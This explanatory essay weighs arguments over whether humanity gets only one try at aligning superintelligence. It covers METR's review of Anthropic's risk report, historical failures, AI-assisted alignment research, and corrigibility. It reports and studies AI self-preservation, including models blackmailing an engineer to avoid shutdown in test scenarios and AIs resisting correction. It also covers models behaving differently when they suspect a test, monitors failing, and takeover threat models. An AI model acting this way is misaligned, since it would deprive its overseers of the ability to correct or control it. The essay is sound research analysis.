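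Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. It started with the claim that the models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, published its assessment on 20 October as *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers thought Anthropic's conclusion was probably right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

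Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but the reviewers made no redactions and did not change their conclusions.

The review assessed risk and is not evidence that any model has tried to take over. Its main reason for reassurance is that *p* in the threshold formula is low, which reveals little about what the models would do if *p* were high. An AI with no realistic chance of success would make no attempt, whether it was well aligned or waiting for a better chance, so the absence of attempts so far is weak evidence of how more capable models would behave.

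While AIs are less capable, people also have a chance to see failures that are still survivable. How long that chance lasts depends on how quickly the models improve. One limitation listed in Anthropic's report is that relevant capabilities and behaviour might change suddenly with scale. If they did, AIs might spend very little time at the stage where they would be tempted to make an attempt but likely to fail.

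### Whether people would act on a warning

Many defenders of the argument accept that warning shots are possible but doubt that people would respond adequately. The cause of a failed attack would rarely be clear. The company responsible could call it a software fault or blame an unrealistic test, its competitors could say that their own models were different, and all of them would have a commercial reason to continue.

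Engineers have missed warnings before, even with lives at stake. NASA found damage to the seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets as early as 1981. Because the shuttle kept returning safely, managers came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. In January 1986 a seal failed and the shuttle Challenger broke apart, killing all seven people aboard.

A dramatic accident can have a much larger effect than a series of small ones. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 caused no immediate deaths, but it led to much stricter rules and better operator training. American regulators approved no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012, although high costs and weak demand for electricity also contributed. An AI that openly tried to seize power might alarm governments in the same way.

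The response to the July incident has been somewhere in between. UK AISI tightened its controls on internet access, began introducing monitoring that could stop an agent during a test, and published an account of what had gone wrong. Anthropic separately investigated its model's behaviour. OpenAI, Meta and Google disclosed incidents of their own that summer and autumn. These were improvements, but the companies continued to release more capable models. Nobody had died and no AI had tried to take over, so this is only limited evidence of what people would do after a more serious warning.

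The risk that remains after a failed attempt depends largely on how far people go in response. Suppose ten AIs try to take over, one after another, each with a 20% chance of success. The first attempt will probably fail, but if people change nothing, the chance that all ten fail is only about 11%. If the first failure leads people to halve the chance of success for each of the other nine, the chance of surviving all ten rises to about 31%. If people stop building such AIs after the first failure, the overall chance of survival is 80%.

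## Whether everything must be solved before the first superintelligence

If a takeover attempt fails, the survivors can find out what went wrong and build something safer. The one-try premise is that if the makers of the first superintelligence got its goals badly wrong, its takeover would succeed and nobody could correct the mistake.

That claim is about what people can do after a failure. It doesn't address how much they can learn before one, and critics and defenders of the argument often misunderstand each other because they confuse the two.

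In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares describe the central difficulty as a gap between "before" and "after". Before the gap, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to stop people from changing its goals. After it, the AI would succeed if it tried. Engineers can test their ideas only before the gap. Once they cross it, according to a passage that Adler quotes, "all alignment solutions must already be in place and working". The deadline is the moment of crossing, so engineers can use what they learn from earlier failures if those lessons still hold afterward.

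### Two space probes and a line of forts

Yudkowsky doubts that they would. He explains why in his May 2026 essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, using three historical cases in which serious people prepared carefully and still failed.

NASA's Viking 1 lander touched down on Mars in 1976. Nobody could go there to repair it, so its engineers built it to accept new software by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the lander could no longer receive instructions, including any that could undo the mistake. NASA tried to work out where the antenna was pointing but never regained contact.

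People who plan to retrain or switch off a misbehaving AI rely on a similar repair channel. If a fault disables the channel, they are no better off than they would be without it. Adler applies the same reasoning to plans for detecting bad goals early and shutting the AI down before it escapes, because both the detection and the shutdown would have to work the first time they mattered. He is a little torn, since such a scheme ought to add some safety.

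A superintelligence that tried to kill humanity would probably succeed. If an AI had a 20% chance of having dangerous goals and a separate safeguard missed 30% of such cases, the safeguard would reduce the risk to 6%. Viking 1 shows how useful being able to send repairs remotely can be, because NASA planned for about 90 days of work on the surface and got more than six years. But unlike the lander, an AI with dangerous goals might interfere with its own repairs, and the safeguard would then be most likely to fail when people needed it.

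The Mars Observer, which cost $813 million, left Earth in September 1992. NASA lost contact with it eleven months later, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Investigators think fuel and oxidiser vapour leaked past a valve during the flight, collected in the pipes and exploded when the spacecraft prepared to use its engine. NASA had experience from earlier probes, test chambers that simulated space and an excellent understanding of the physics, but no test on Earth had reproduced eleven months of slow leakage in zero gravity.

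NASA recovered from this by launching Mars Global Surveyor in 1996 with copies of several of the lost instruments, and that mission worked. If humanity lost to a superintelligence, nobody would be able to try again.

France began building the Maginot Line, a chain of forts along its borders, in 1929. The forts would have been very effective in the First World War. French commanders left the Ardennes forest lightly defended. They expected a German army to need at least three days, and probably a week, to get through it, which would give them time to bring up troops. In May 1940 the Germans got through faster, and France surrendered within weeks. The French had learned a lot from the earlier war, but some of it misled them.

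Commenters who knew the military history objected that the Maginot Line did what its planners wanted. It pushed the main German attack away from the Franco-German border, so that France could meet it with a field army in one great battle, which France then lost. The lesson still mostly holds, because the French plan as a whole failed and France could not try another. Yudkowsky adds that French commanders had ignored war games in which Germany got through the Ardennes.

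A stronger objection to the analogy, from a different comment, is that Germany also had one try in 1940, and its plan worked. Having one try makes failure permanent but doesn't make it likely, because each side in a war only has to make fewer mistakes than the other.

One commenter asked whether an AI attempting a takeover would have the same problem, since it too would be doing something unprecedented. Others replied that a superintelligence would plan much better than its opponents, and that it might survive a failed attempt by hiding what it had done. The first reply assumes a large gap in ability. If the gap is smaller, the question is fair, and the answer depends on whether people notice the attempt and respond.

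### What the premise claims

Yudkowsky thinks that work on weaker AIs can help. By his account, the Mars Observer probe would have failed much earlier if NASA had known less. But he thinks people may not learn enough, because they can learn only from experiments that leave everyone alive when something goes wrong. The AIs in those experiments are weaker, and any that reason correctly will see that they cannot win. By the time an AI can win, many conditions have changed at once, and "there just isn't a nonlethal way to test out lethal levels of superintelligence".

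He compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion. Both an honest person and a thief who hopes to get the billion will repay the ten dollars. The test fails even if the borrower's character never changes, because having the billion puts them in a different situation.

He also denies wanting people to work out a safe design from pure theory. He says many readers mistook MIRI's earlier mathematical papers for attempts to prove an AI safe. He bases his practical advice on how good engineers choose their projects. An aerospace engineer would refuse to build a contagious virus that reversed ageing, however careful the process, because nobody has a good enough theory of what the finished virus would look like. Yudkowsky thinks scientists understand ageing far better than they understand what goes on inside a language model.

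One commenter asked whether the premise that people get only one try adds anything to the statement that extinction is irreversible, since it would be redundant if every extinction risk allowed only one. The most useful answer distinguishes a deadline, before which people can try repeatedly, from a try whose failure prevents any more. With enough warning of an approaching asteroid, people could send a spacecraft to deflect it, watch the attempt fail and send another. If they relied on a shield close to Earth, they could not see whether it worked until the asteroid arrived. Aligning a superintelligence is like relying on the shield, with the further disadvantage that running the test creates the danger.

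Understood this way, the one-try premise follows almost directly from the success premise. People who reject the one-try premise usually think the AI might fail, or might behave badly in ways that leave humans in charge.

### How much people can learn beforehand

In 2022, Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, published an influential reply to Yudkowsky titled *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He accepts that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but objects that Yudkowsky often moves from this to the much stronger claim that they can learn nothing about alignment from earlier experiments and failures.

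Christiano expects alignment research to be fairly normal science. Researchers can build small models of alignment failures, set standards they can't yet meet for understanding an AI's internal workings, and work on open theoretical questions. He thinks alignment is unusual because companies can make valuable products without solving it. When a bridge collapses, its builders are forced to change the design, but no one faces that pressure with an AI that behaves well until it can take control. He therefore thinks the lack of a second try makes the problem much harder for institutions but only somewhat harder for scientists.

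Carlsmith argues more generally that any action is a critical try if a false assumption would get people killed. Someone who drinks from a new bottle of water is betting their life that nobody has poisoned it, and couldn't learn from the mistake. People don't worry about this because poison is so unlikely, which suggests that having only one try is frightening only when there is good reason to expect failure.

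He adds that people sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as with the Moon landing. NASA managed this by rehearsing nearly everything. Robotic Surveyor craft had already landed softly on the Moon, and two months before Apollo 11, the crew of Apollo 10 flew a lunar module to within about 15 kilometres of the surface and back. The James Webb Space Telescope, launched in 2021, had 344 parts or steps, each of which could have ruined the mission if it failed, and the telescope was too far away for a crew to repair. Everything necessary went right, though it cost about $10 billion and was more than a decade late.

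These successes are good evidence that a one-try project is not hopeless. They also show how much it takes to do one well, and how much depends on realistic rehearsals. An AI might recognise a rehearsal and behave differently during it, a problem that Apollo 10 did not face when it rehearsed the Moon landing.

In the discussion under Yudkowsky's essay, his defenders complained that Christiano and others had answered a claim he doesn't make. Explaining that selling pictures brings in money doesn't answer whether a painter will sell enough of them to pay the rent. Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher whose earlier criticism came up in the thread, then restated that he agrees there will be critical tries but expects preparation with weaker AIs to reduce the chance of catastrophe substantially. He thinks Yudkowsky has never properly explained why it wouldn't.

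The remaining disagreement is about how far lessons from weaker AIs hold for stronger ones in different conditions. As another commenter observed, this is a question of degree, and the essay contains no argument that could settle it.

The amount that transfers from weaker AIs to a superintelligence matters a great deal. Suppose an alignment method has 20 faults that would each be fatal in a superintelligence, and that work on weaker AIs has the same independent chance of exposing each one. If that chance is 90%, the probability of finding all 20 is 0.9^20, or about 12%. If it is 99%, the probability is about 82%. Someone who expects 90% transfer could truthfully say both that people will learn nearly everything they need and that they will probably die. With three faults, 90% transfer would give a 73% chance of finding them all. Nobody knows how many such faults there are, and finding one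 might make others easier to find.

One long comment in the thread suggests three things that could change at the critical moment. The AI might have a new design or training process, since companies usually combine several improvements in each model. It might recognise that it was now running a company's research rather than being tested. Its goals might also change, because thousands of copies working together for months would encounter ideas and arguments that no test had contained.

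The same commenter expects several critical tries, because each generation of AI would help to build the next and any of them could go wrong. If two independent tries each had a one-in-three chance of failure, the chance that at least one would fail is 56%. Yet the commenter, who is broadly on Yudkowsky's side, thinks people would have about a two-in-three chance of getting through if their only difficulties were having a single critical try and the usual optimism of people running a project. The commenter puts the chance of failure under the companies' present plans at 80% or 90%, because of the added problems of secrecy, poor understanding of how AI works and, above all, competition.

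They also suggest two ways to improve the odds. Very realistic tests would make the critical moment less novel. Monitoring, several layers of protection and rewards for cooperative AIs would make a failure less likely to be fatal. Neither approach requires a complete theory of alignment, but both would have to work against an AI that might be trying to defeat them.

### Evidence from alignment training in 2026

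Although nobody can measure transfer across the gap, several researchers in 2026 measured whether alignment training carries over from one kind of situation to another in today's models.

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes did things like blackmailing an engineer to prevent a shutdown in fictional scenarios. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained older Claude models to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas. This reduced the models' own misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, although giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma oneself. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why.

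They also tried the obvious approach of training on cases that closely resembled the test. This improved the test scores but not the results of separate audits. So alignment training can carry over to very different situations, but a good score can be misleading when developers have trained on similar cases. A company that looked only at the test could not have told whether its training had carried over or had only raised the score.

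Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that earlier training can change what a model learns from later training. They took models that had learned to predict text and, before the usual alignment training, trained them on artificial documents discussing a specification of how the model should behave. Two models with identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which specification the documents had discussed.

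Developers can use this to steer a model, and Li and colleagues used it to substantially reduce misbehaviour in scenarios like the blackmail one. But it also means the examples in alignment training don't determine which values a model learns. The same thing happened on a small scale in CoinRun, where reaching the end of the level and collecting the coin earned the same reward.

All of this concerns models that have no realistic chance of taking over. *Broadening the training set for alignment* illustrates the gap between these models and one that could take over with an image-recognition program that has learned to identify forks. Recognizing a slightly different fork from a familiar angle is a mild test, while recognizing a two-pronged wooden fork from below, through a glass table, is much harder. Most safety tests resemble the mild test, while training a chatbot and hoping it will behave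 well when it runs the world resembles the hard one. This helps explain how *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, originally an internal Anthropic document, can describe most current language models as pretty well aligned and still consider alignment unsolved.

Tests may also be becoming less like real use in one important respect, since the newer Anthropic models that UK AISI studied after the July incident were more likely to suspect they were being tested. Engineers in other fields rarely have this problem. They can put a dummy of the right weight in a spacecraft and expect the craft to fly as it would with a person aboard. A commenter under Yudkowsky's essay imagines spacecraft software that always detects whether it is being tested and can act differently, when nobody can read the code to check whether it does.

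A model's suspicion that it is being tested doesn't show that it behaves worse when it thinks nobody is testing it. It may also consider the possibility of a test without believing it. If it suspected a test just as often in ordinary use, its suspicion would do little to distinguish tests from real use, and it might behave equally well in both. The risk comes from an AI that can reliably tell them apart. A superintelligence that controlled factories and laboratories would have much better evidence that its situation was real than a model in a simulated office does.

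### Whether the argument holds the world still

Critics also object that the argument assumes today's researchers, with today's methods, would suddenly face a superintelligence. In that scenario, people would need every solution in advance, because nothing useful would happen between now and then.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, finds this problem in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He has a lot of sympathy for its qualified thesis, that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone, but he objects when the book drops the qualification, as the title does. The unqualified thesis also assumes that superintelligence will arrive either in a world much like today's or in a different world where the differences won't help.

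Shlegeris expects the world to be very different by the time the first superintelligence is built. People might have used powerful AIs for years, and researchers would have seen many of them do unintended things with noticeably bad consequences. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares rely on the claim that none of this would change the outcome, but say almost nothing to support it. Still, he isn't confident that people will survive. Many of the reasons for hope require every company with a dangerous model to apply safety measures competently, which he considers very uncertain.

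The three historical cases partly supply a defence, since NASA and the French army both failed despite having relevant experience and years to prepare. They don't establish that preparation will be insufficient, only that it can be. A better defence is that companies might not use what they learn. The commenter who listed the changes at the critical moment describes war games run by the AI Futures Project, in which AIs warned company leaders that they could not reliably align the next model and needed more time. The leaders overruled them because a competitor would have pulled ahead. People were playing these roles, so the games are evidence of what informed players find believable, not of what real executives would do.

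In her Asterisk review, Collier traces the idea that people get only one shot at alignment to a belief in sudden progress. She argues that this would be true if today's AIs were so unlike a superintelligence that people could learn nothing from studying them. If AI improves continuously, even quite fast, she expects more than one shot. She points out that progress has followed fairly predictable trends, and that AIs have spent years between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, a gap Yudkowsky once expected them to cross in almost no time.

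Christiano sees no reason for developers to align a weak AI and then rely on that alignment to hold in a vastly stronger one, because they can keep training the AI as it gradually becomes more capable. *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* also says that researchers can study deception before it becomes dangerous, including an AI's tendency to look better aligned than it is.

Yudkowsky has replied to Collier that his own arguments don't depend on a sudden jump. He gives the example of France in 1940, which had no time to rebuild its defences even though the German army crossed the border one battalion at a time. Another writer in the thread compares gradual AI progress to testing ever larger bombs when one of them might ignite the atmosphere. Tests at a tenth and then two-tenths of the final power give little reassurance about the full-sized bomb unless someone can explain why the small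 tests are informative.

The bomb is an unusually bad case, because the atmosphere either ignites or doesn't. AI faults often appear in milder forms first, as in the blackmail scenarios. But the reply is right that gradual progress is not enough by itself. Suppose researchers need six months to find a set of faults, correct them and check the result, and each round removes half of the remaining faults. If AIs take five years to go from harmless to unbeatable, there is time for ten rounds, which leave about one fault in a thousand. If the change takes six months, there is time for only one round, which leaves half of them, even though progress could be smooth in both cases. More rounds also can't remove faults that stay hidden until the AI is strong enough to win.

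Collier is therefore right that slow progress gives people more chances to learn. Yudkowsky is also right that his argument doesn't require an instantaneous jump, because it requires only that AI become dangerous faster than people can find and fix the faults that matter. That would happen if the transition were short, or if weaker AIs never revealed those faults.

Pinker thinks this view rests on a misunderstanding of engineering. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he wrote that engineers develop AI as they do any other technology, by improving it step by step, testing it before use and continually adjusting it for safety. He borrowed the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that civil engineers don't talk about building bridges that stay up, because staying up is part of what they mean by a bridge. By this reasoning, an AI that harmed its users would be a bad product.

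This describes ordinary faults quite well. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, tried to persuade a journalist to leave his wife. Companies had strong reasons to prevent such behaviour. By the time Collier wrote her review, ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, and open hostility of that kind was extremely rare.

Defenders answer that bridges became safe partly because engineers learned from the ones that collapsed. After the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State collapsed in a moderate wind in 1940, engineers learned to test their designs in wind tunnels. Pinker's account of how engineers make things safe includes corrections after a failure, which the one-try premise rules out. Russell himself has warned for years that AI could escape human control, and he used the bridge remark to urge AI researchers to treat safety as part of their job. Ordinary engineering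 is good evidence that companies will fix faults their customers can see, but much weaker evidence that they will fix an AI that has a reason to hide its faults until it no longer needs customers.

### Having earlier AIs do the research

Many of the more optimistic researchers hope that AIs will do most of the remaining work on alignment. People would build AIs about as capable as the best human scientists, or slightly more capable, and keep them under close control. Thousands of copies would then work out how to align their successors. This plan is the most direct answer to the demand for a finished solution, because people would only need AIs safe and capable enough to help find one.

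Christiano expects AIs to be useful for alignment research before they can overpower anyone. They can suggest ideas, find flaws in proposals and recommend changes. He thinks that by the time they can double the pace of AI research overall, they should also be able to greatly speed up alignment work. People could check the results, because in most fields verifying a good idea is much easier than coming up with one.

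Yudkowsky's essay parodies the plan with a story about a French general in 1929. The general proposes to kidnap a German infant, raise him to answer questions truthfully, and ask him how to defeat Germany when he is old enough to know but too young to think of lying. Yudkowsky says the difficulties would need an essay of their own. One sympathetic commenter was disappointed that he didn't write it, since so many thoughtful people rely on this plan.

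That commenter then listed the objections they expected. An AI might have to be both very capable and very well aligned before it could solve alignment, which would make the plan circular. Controlling such AIs might also be a critical try, because they might produce useful research only after people could no longer stop them. And research that makes AIs more capable may be much easier to automate than alignment research, because a real advance in alignment is often harder to recognise than a higher benchmark score.

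The last of these matters because AI help shortens both timetables. Suppose that, at today's pace, alignment would take ten more years and superintelligence five. If AIs make both kinds of research ten times faster, alignment takes a year and superintelligence six months, so alignment still comes too late. If AIs speed up alignment research tenfold but superintelligence research only fourfold, alignment takes a year and superintelligence fifteen months, so alignment is solved first. People could get the same result by spending more of the AIs' time on alignment, but a company that did so would risk falling behind its competitors. Christiano accepts that AI assistance doesn't eliminate the problem.

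Control methods also have limits. *Returning to ARC* reports that even people who are optimistic about monitoring AIs typically expect these methods to fail eventually, when people can no longer recognise malicious behaviour even after someone points it out. Nobody knows when that will happen. The different methods are likely to fail at around the same time, plausibly before AIs are superhuman in every domain, so combining them may give less protection than it seems to.

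People who disagree about this plan are partly disagreeing about which moment counts as the critical try. It could be the decision to hand the research over, the first time the AIs could take over if they all conspired, or the launch of the superintelligence they eventually design. One commenter who is fairly hopeful about the plan thinks most of the danger is in the handover. Someone who appears to be Yudkowsky accepts in a reply that AIs beyond a certain level could easily align their successors. He adds that he would count it as a victory to have a group of AI geniuses able to keep the world stable and wise enough to notice that they could not align the next system. So the most careful form of the argument requires people to solve only enough problems before the first very capable AI that they can trust the AIs to solve the rest.

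## How close to perfect alignment has to be

People who say that alignment must be perfect may mean that an AI's goals must match human values exactly, that its behaviour must never fail, or that every AI in the world must be safe. These are very different standards. An AI with slightly wrong goals might do no lasting harm if people could correct it. Even a flawless AI at one company might not stop a competitor from building a lethal one.

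### What Yudkowsky and Soares ask for

Yudkowsky thinks an AI would need to match human values exactly only if people let it shape the whole future and had no power to stop it. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, he considers such an AI far out of reach for a first attempt. He says he isn't asking for that, a proof of alignment, or absolute certainty that an AI won't kill everyone. He writes that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment", and he would accept a powerful AI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, as long as it could carry out a task large enough to stop others from building a lethal one.

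This is much more lenient than the standards for other dangerous technologies. American regulators want the chance of serious damage to a nuclear reactor's core to stay below about one in 10,000 a year. Yudkowsky asks for so little because he thinks almost all the difficulty is in getting away from near-certain extinction. He expects that anyone who managed that could bring the risk below 5% with only slightly more effort. That makes sense if people either understand alignment or don't, but if progress comes in small steps, going from 50% to 5% might take as much work as everything before it.

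He and Soares also reject the demand for proof. On their book's website, *If Anyone Builds It*, they answer "No" to the question *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?* and give an example from computer security. A designer might prove from a circuit diagram that no program can change a protected memory cell without writing to it. But rapidly changing the cells on either side can disturb the protected one electrically, because real transistors don't behave exactly like the ones in the diagram. They compare AI development to a car heading for a cliff rather than one with faulty seatbelts, and say their concern is not a small risk that is hard to rule out.

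### Yampolskiy's demand for no failures

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, sets a much stricter standard. In *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016), he writes that the goal of cybersecurity is to reduce the number of successful attacks, while AI safety has to "make sure zero attacks succeed in bypassing the safety mechanisms". (The second author appears to be Microsoft's spelling checker.) He adds that nobody can achieve this, because every security system eventually fails, and that a single failure of a superintelligence may leave no chance of recovery.

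Yampolskiy put it more strongly on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024 (*Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*). He said that surviving the next hundred years would mean creating "the most complex software ever on the first try with zero bugs" and then keeping it free of bugs for a century or more. He called this a perpetual safety machine, as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. Fridman said in his introduction that Yampolskiy puts the chance of doom above 99.99%.

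*Why They Disagree* (2025) lists the premises of his reasoning. Nobody has ever kept a complex program free of bugs indefinitely. Formal verification, or mathematically proving that a program has certain properties, can approach certainty but never reach it. A system that modifies itself can also store parts of its code elsewhere, so a guarantee about the code people checked might not cover the whole system.

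Preventing every successful attack is hard, but it is much easier than removing every bug. Large programs contain thousands of bugs that never seriously harm anyone, and a system with several safeguards can keep working when one fails. A superintelligence would need to be free of bugs only if any bug at all could be fatal, and the comparison with perpetual motion doesn't establish that.

The argument also depends on how the risk changes over time. If the chance of disaster were 1% every year, the total risk over a century would be about 63%, and over a long enough period it would approach 100%. But if the chance started at 1% and halved each year, the total risk would stay below 2% forever. Yampolskiy expects the opposite, because AIs will keep improving and rewriting themselves. His worry is reasonable if people keep building stronger systems, but it is less convincing if an aligned superintelligence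 helps make each later system safer.

In a 2022 journal article, Yampolskiy accepted that people may be able to control some AIs in certain situations, but he thought partial control would probably be insufficient in most cases. In Info-Tech Research Group's *Our Guest Roman Yampolskiy Discusses*, he puts the chance of building a perpetual safety machine at "close to zero" rather than zero, partly because his argument might contain a mistake.

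### When one safe AI is not enough

Even if one company aligns its superintelligence, another company's failure to align its own could still kill everyone. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky expects that five other developers will be able to destroy the world within two years after the leading developer can. If each of the six had an independent 95% chance of building a safe system, the chance that all six systems would be safe would be about 74%.

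He thinks the first safe system has to do something powerful enough to stop the others, which he calls a pivotal use. His example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that companies use to train AI, though he says this mildly overestimates the power required. If that system could do this, people wouldn't have to align all six, and only the first system's 5% chance of failure would matter. But an AI able to stop every competitor could probably also take over, so this plan makes the alignment of that one system extremely important.

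*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) comes closer to requiring safety everywhere. It calls for measures to ensure that any superintelligence people develop is safe and can protect humanity, partly because the world may need a safe one to defend it against a rogue one. It leaves open whether people can build one that is assured to be safe, and proposes using a trustworthy AI without goals of its own to help scientists find out. If defences were good enough to stop a rogue system, people could survive some unsafe AIs, and the standard for each developer would be lower.

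### Why leaving out one value might matter

Human values have many parts, and an AI that lacked just one might create a bad future even if it had all the others. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* (from If Anyone Builds It), Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that shares every human value except the desire for novelty. It would find the best possible day and repeat it forever. They don't expect this to happen, because engineers who could give an AI all the other values could almost surely keep it from escaping their control before they finished working on it. They argue from this case that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time may not be 95% nice, and that people shouldn't count on it to give them a reasonable share of the future.

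Suppose a good life has 20 ingredients, each scored from 0 to 1, and an AI provides 19 of them in full and none of the last. If the scores are added, people get 95% of what they want. If the scores are multiplied, people get nothing. Some human needs are more like multiplication, since no amount of food makes up for having no water, while others are more like addition, since people can live well without music. The claim that human values are fragile depends on enough of them being like multiplication that an AI is likely to miss one.

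The repeated day would be a terrible waste of the future, but the people living it would be alive, so the engineers who produced that outcome would have solved alignment by Yudkowsky's standard in *AGI Ruin*. Fragile values are therefore a better reason to expect a near miss to ruin the future than to expect it to kill everyone. To cause extinction, the AI would have to lack a value that keeps people alive, or have another use for the matter and energy they need.

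### What happens when a machine pursues an incomplete goal too far

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a more exact result about missing values. In their model, a person cares about *L* attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but resources are limited. The person gives a robot a goal that includes only *J* of these attributes (*J* < *L*), and the robot pursues that goal as far as it can.

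If the world settles into a final state, every attribute the goal left out ends up at its lowest possible level. If one of them were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that counts towards its goal, so the state would not be final.

This isn't always a disaster, because the lowest level might be tolerable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore ask when the robot is certain to push the person's utility, a measure of how well off the person is, below any level we choose. They find two conditions:

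- For every level of utility, the set of possible states at least that good must be compact. Loosely, this means that changing the world too much in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one attribute that the goal leaves out must be able to fall far enough.

When both conditions hold, the result applies to every incomplete goal of this kind and every method of pursuing it. The first condition holds, for example, if further increases in each attribute bring diminishing benefit for the resources they use and some technical assumptions are met.

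Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four scores, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose the first two scores start at 1 and the last two at 7, so utility is 16. The designers tell the system to maximise only revenue and engagement. As it raises these two equally and lets the others fall, utility peaks at 20 when all four scores are 5. If the system continues until diversity and well-being reach zero, revenue and engagement rise to about 7.1 each and utility drops to 14.1, lower than at the start.

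The incomplete goal helped at first and became harmful only when the system pursued it too far. People might therefore see good results from a weak AI and bad ones from a stronger AI with the same goal. The loss is small in this example because no score can fall below zero, but it could be much worse if the goal left out the oxygen content of the air.

The theorem is proved for a model, so its relevance to a real superintelligence depends on whether the model's assumptions fit. In the model, the robot has a fixed goal, never stops pursuing it and gives no weight to anything the goal leaves out. A real AI might instead have a vague idea of everything people care about but get some of the weights wrong, and the theorem does not cover that kind of error.

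### An AI that accepts correction

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe ways to avoid the loss. If the robot leaves the unmentioned attributes exactly as they were, any progress towards its goal makes the person better off. This is hard in practice because designers don't have a complete list of what an AI should leave alone.

In the other method, the person watches the world and regularly gives the robot a new goal that mentions whatever matters most at the time. In the website example, designers who stopped the system or changed its goal when all four scores reached 5 would have kept the entire gain. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this method can guarantee steady improvement even though every goal is incomplete. Under somewhat stronger assumptions, using both methods together leads to the best possible state.

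The guarantee for regular updates holds only if the robot does not waste resources, changes the world slowly compared with the time people take to react, and does not hinder them from changing its goal. If it could waste resources freely, only switching it off immediately would guarantee against a loss. A superintelligence might act too quickly for people to follow, and might resist correction because a new goal would interfere with its present one.

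Researchers call an AI corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. Christiano has argued that corrigibility doesn't have to be perfect at the start, because an AI that roughly wants to remain correctable would help its makers find and fix its remaining faults. Suppose an AI begins with an error of 10%, and each round of correction halves it. After ten rounds the error is about 0.01%. If the AI instead resists or misleads its makers so that each round increases the error by a fifth, the error grows to about 62% after ten rounds. In this example, whether correction reduces or increases the error matters much more than a modest initial error.

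In a footnote to their page about slight concern for humans, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that the difficulty of specifying all human values matters much less in practice than corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people fix mistakes. They also think people might one day avoid having to list human values by building an AI that wants to do what people mean. But they don't think companies can build either kind of AI with current techniques.

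Their main objection is that corrigibility conflicts with competent planning, since almost any goal gives an AI a reason to prevent shutdown. MIRI's researchers tried and failed to write a formula for an agent that would let people shut it down but wouldn't try to get itself shut down. Yudkowsky compares training a capable planner to accept shutdown with teaching a system that has learned arithmetic that 222 + 222 is 555. The system might repeat that answer in training but would probably go back to real arithmetic on new problems.

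This is a serious objection, but the analogy holds only if resistance to correction is as basic to good planning as addition is to arithmetic. That is likely for an AI that cares only about a distant result, such as the number of paperclips in the universe. It is less clear for one that also cares about how it gets there, as an employee might want a project to succeed without wanting to lock the boss out of the building. MIRI's failure to find a formula shows that the problem is difficult and is a reason to doubt that ordinary training would solve it by accident. It doesn't show that no solution exists, and Yudkowsky doesn't claim that.

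### An AI that cares slightly about people

Even an AI that took over might leave people alive if it cared about them a little. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, estimates in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that keeping humans alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He thinks that would reduce the resources it could eventually reach by less than a billionth. In his view, an AI with total power and no reason to spare people would kill them all as its industry grew, but a very small reason might be enough to prevent this.

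He thinks an AI that had taken over would probably have some such reason, either because it cared itself or because others who cared offered it something in return. He puts the chance of this at about 85%, and the chance that a small reason would still not be enough at about 20%. He adds the risks that an AI might kill people to make its takeover easier or because it wanted them dead. Overall, he guesses that a takeover by misaligned AIs would have a 25% chance of causing extinction and would kill about half of all people on average. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative.

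Yudkowsky replies that a superintelligence would not spare Earth just because doing so required little sacrifice, any more than Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, will send a stranger $77 just because he can afford it. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, he calculates that leaving Earth its sunlight would take the same share of a superintelligence's income as $77 is of the $170 billion Arnault owned.

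If Anyone Builds It's *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?* makes the same point with ants. Most people could easily feed the nearest anthill but never do. Keeping eight billion people alive takes about 800 gigawatts, at 100 watts each, and an AI would use that power for them only if it preferred this to every other use.

These replies are arguments against the idea that people would survive simply because keeping them alive would take little of the AI's resources. They don't answer Greenblatt, who agrees that the AI would need a motive to spare people and thinks it would probably have one. Arnault is also a mixed example, because in 2019 his family and their company pledged €200 million to rebuild Notre-Dame, which they cared about.

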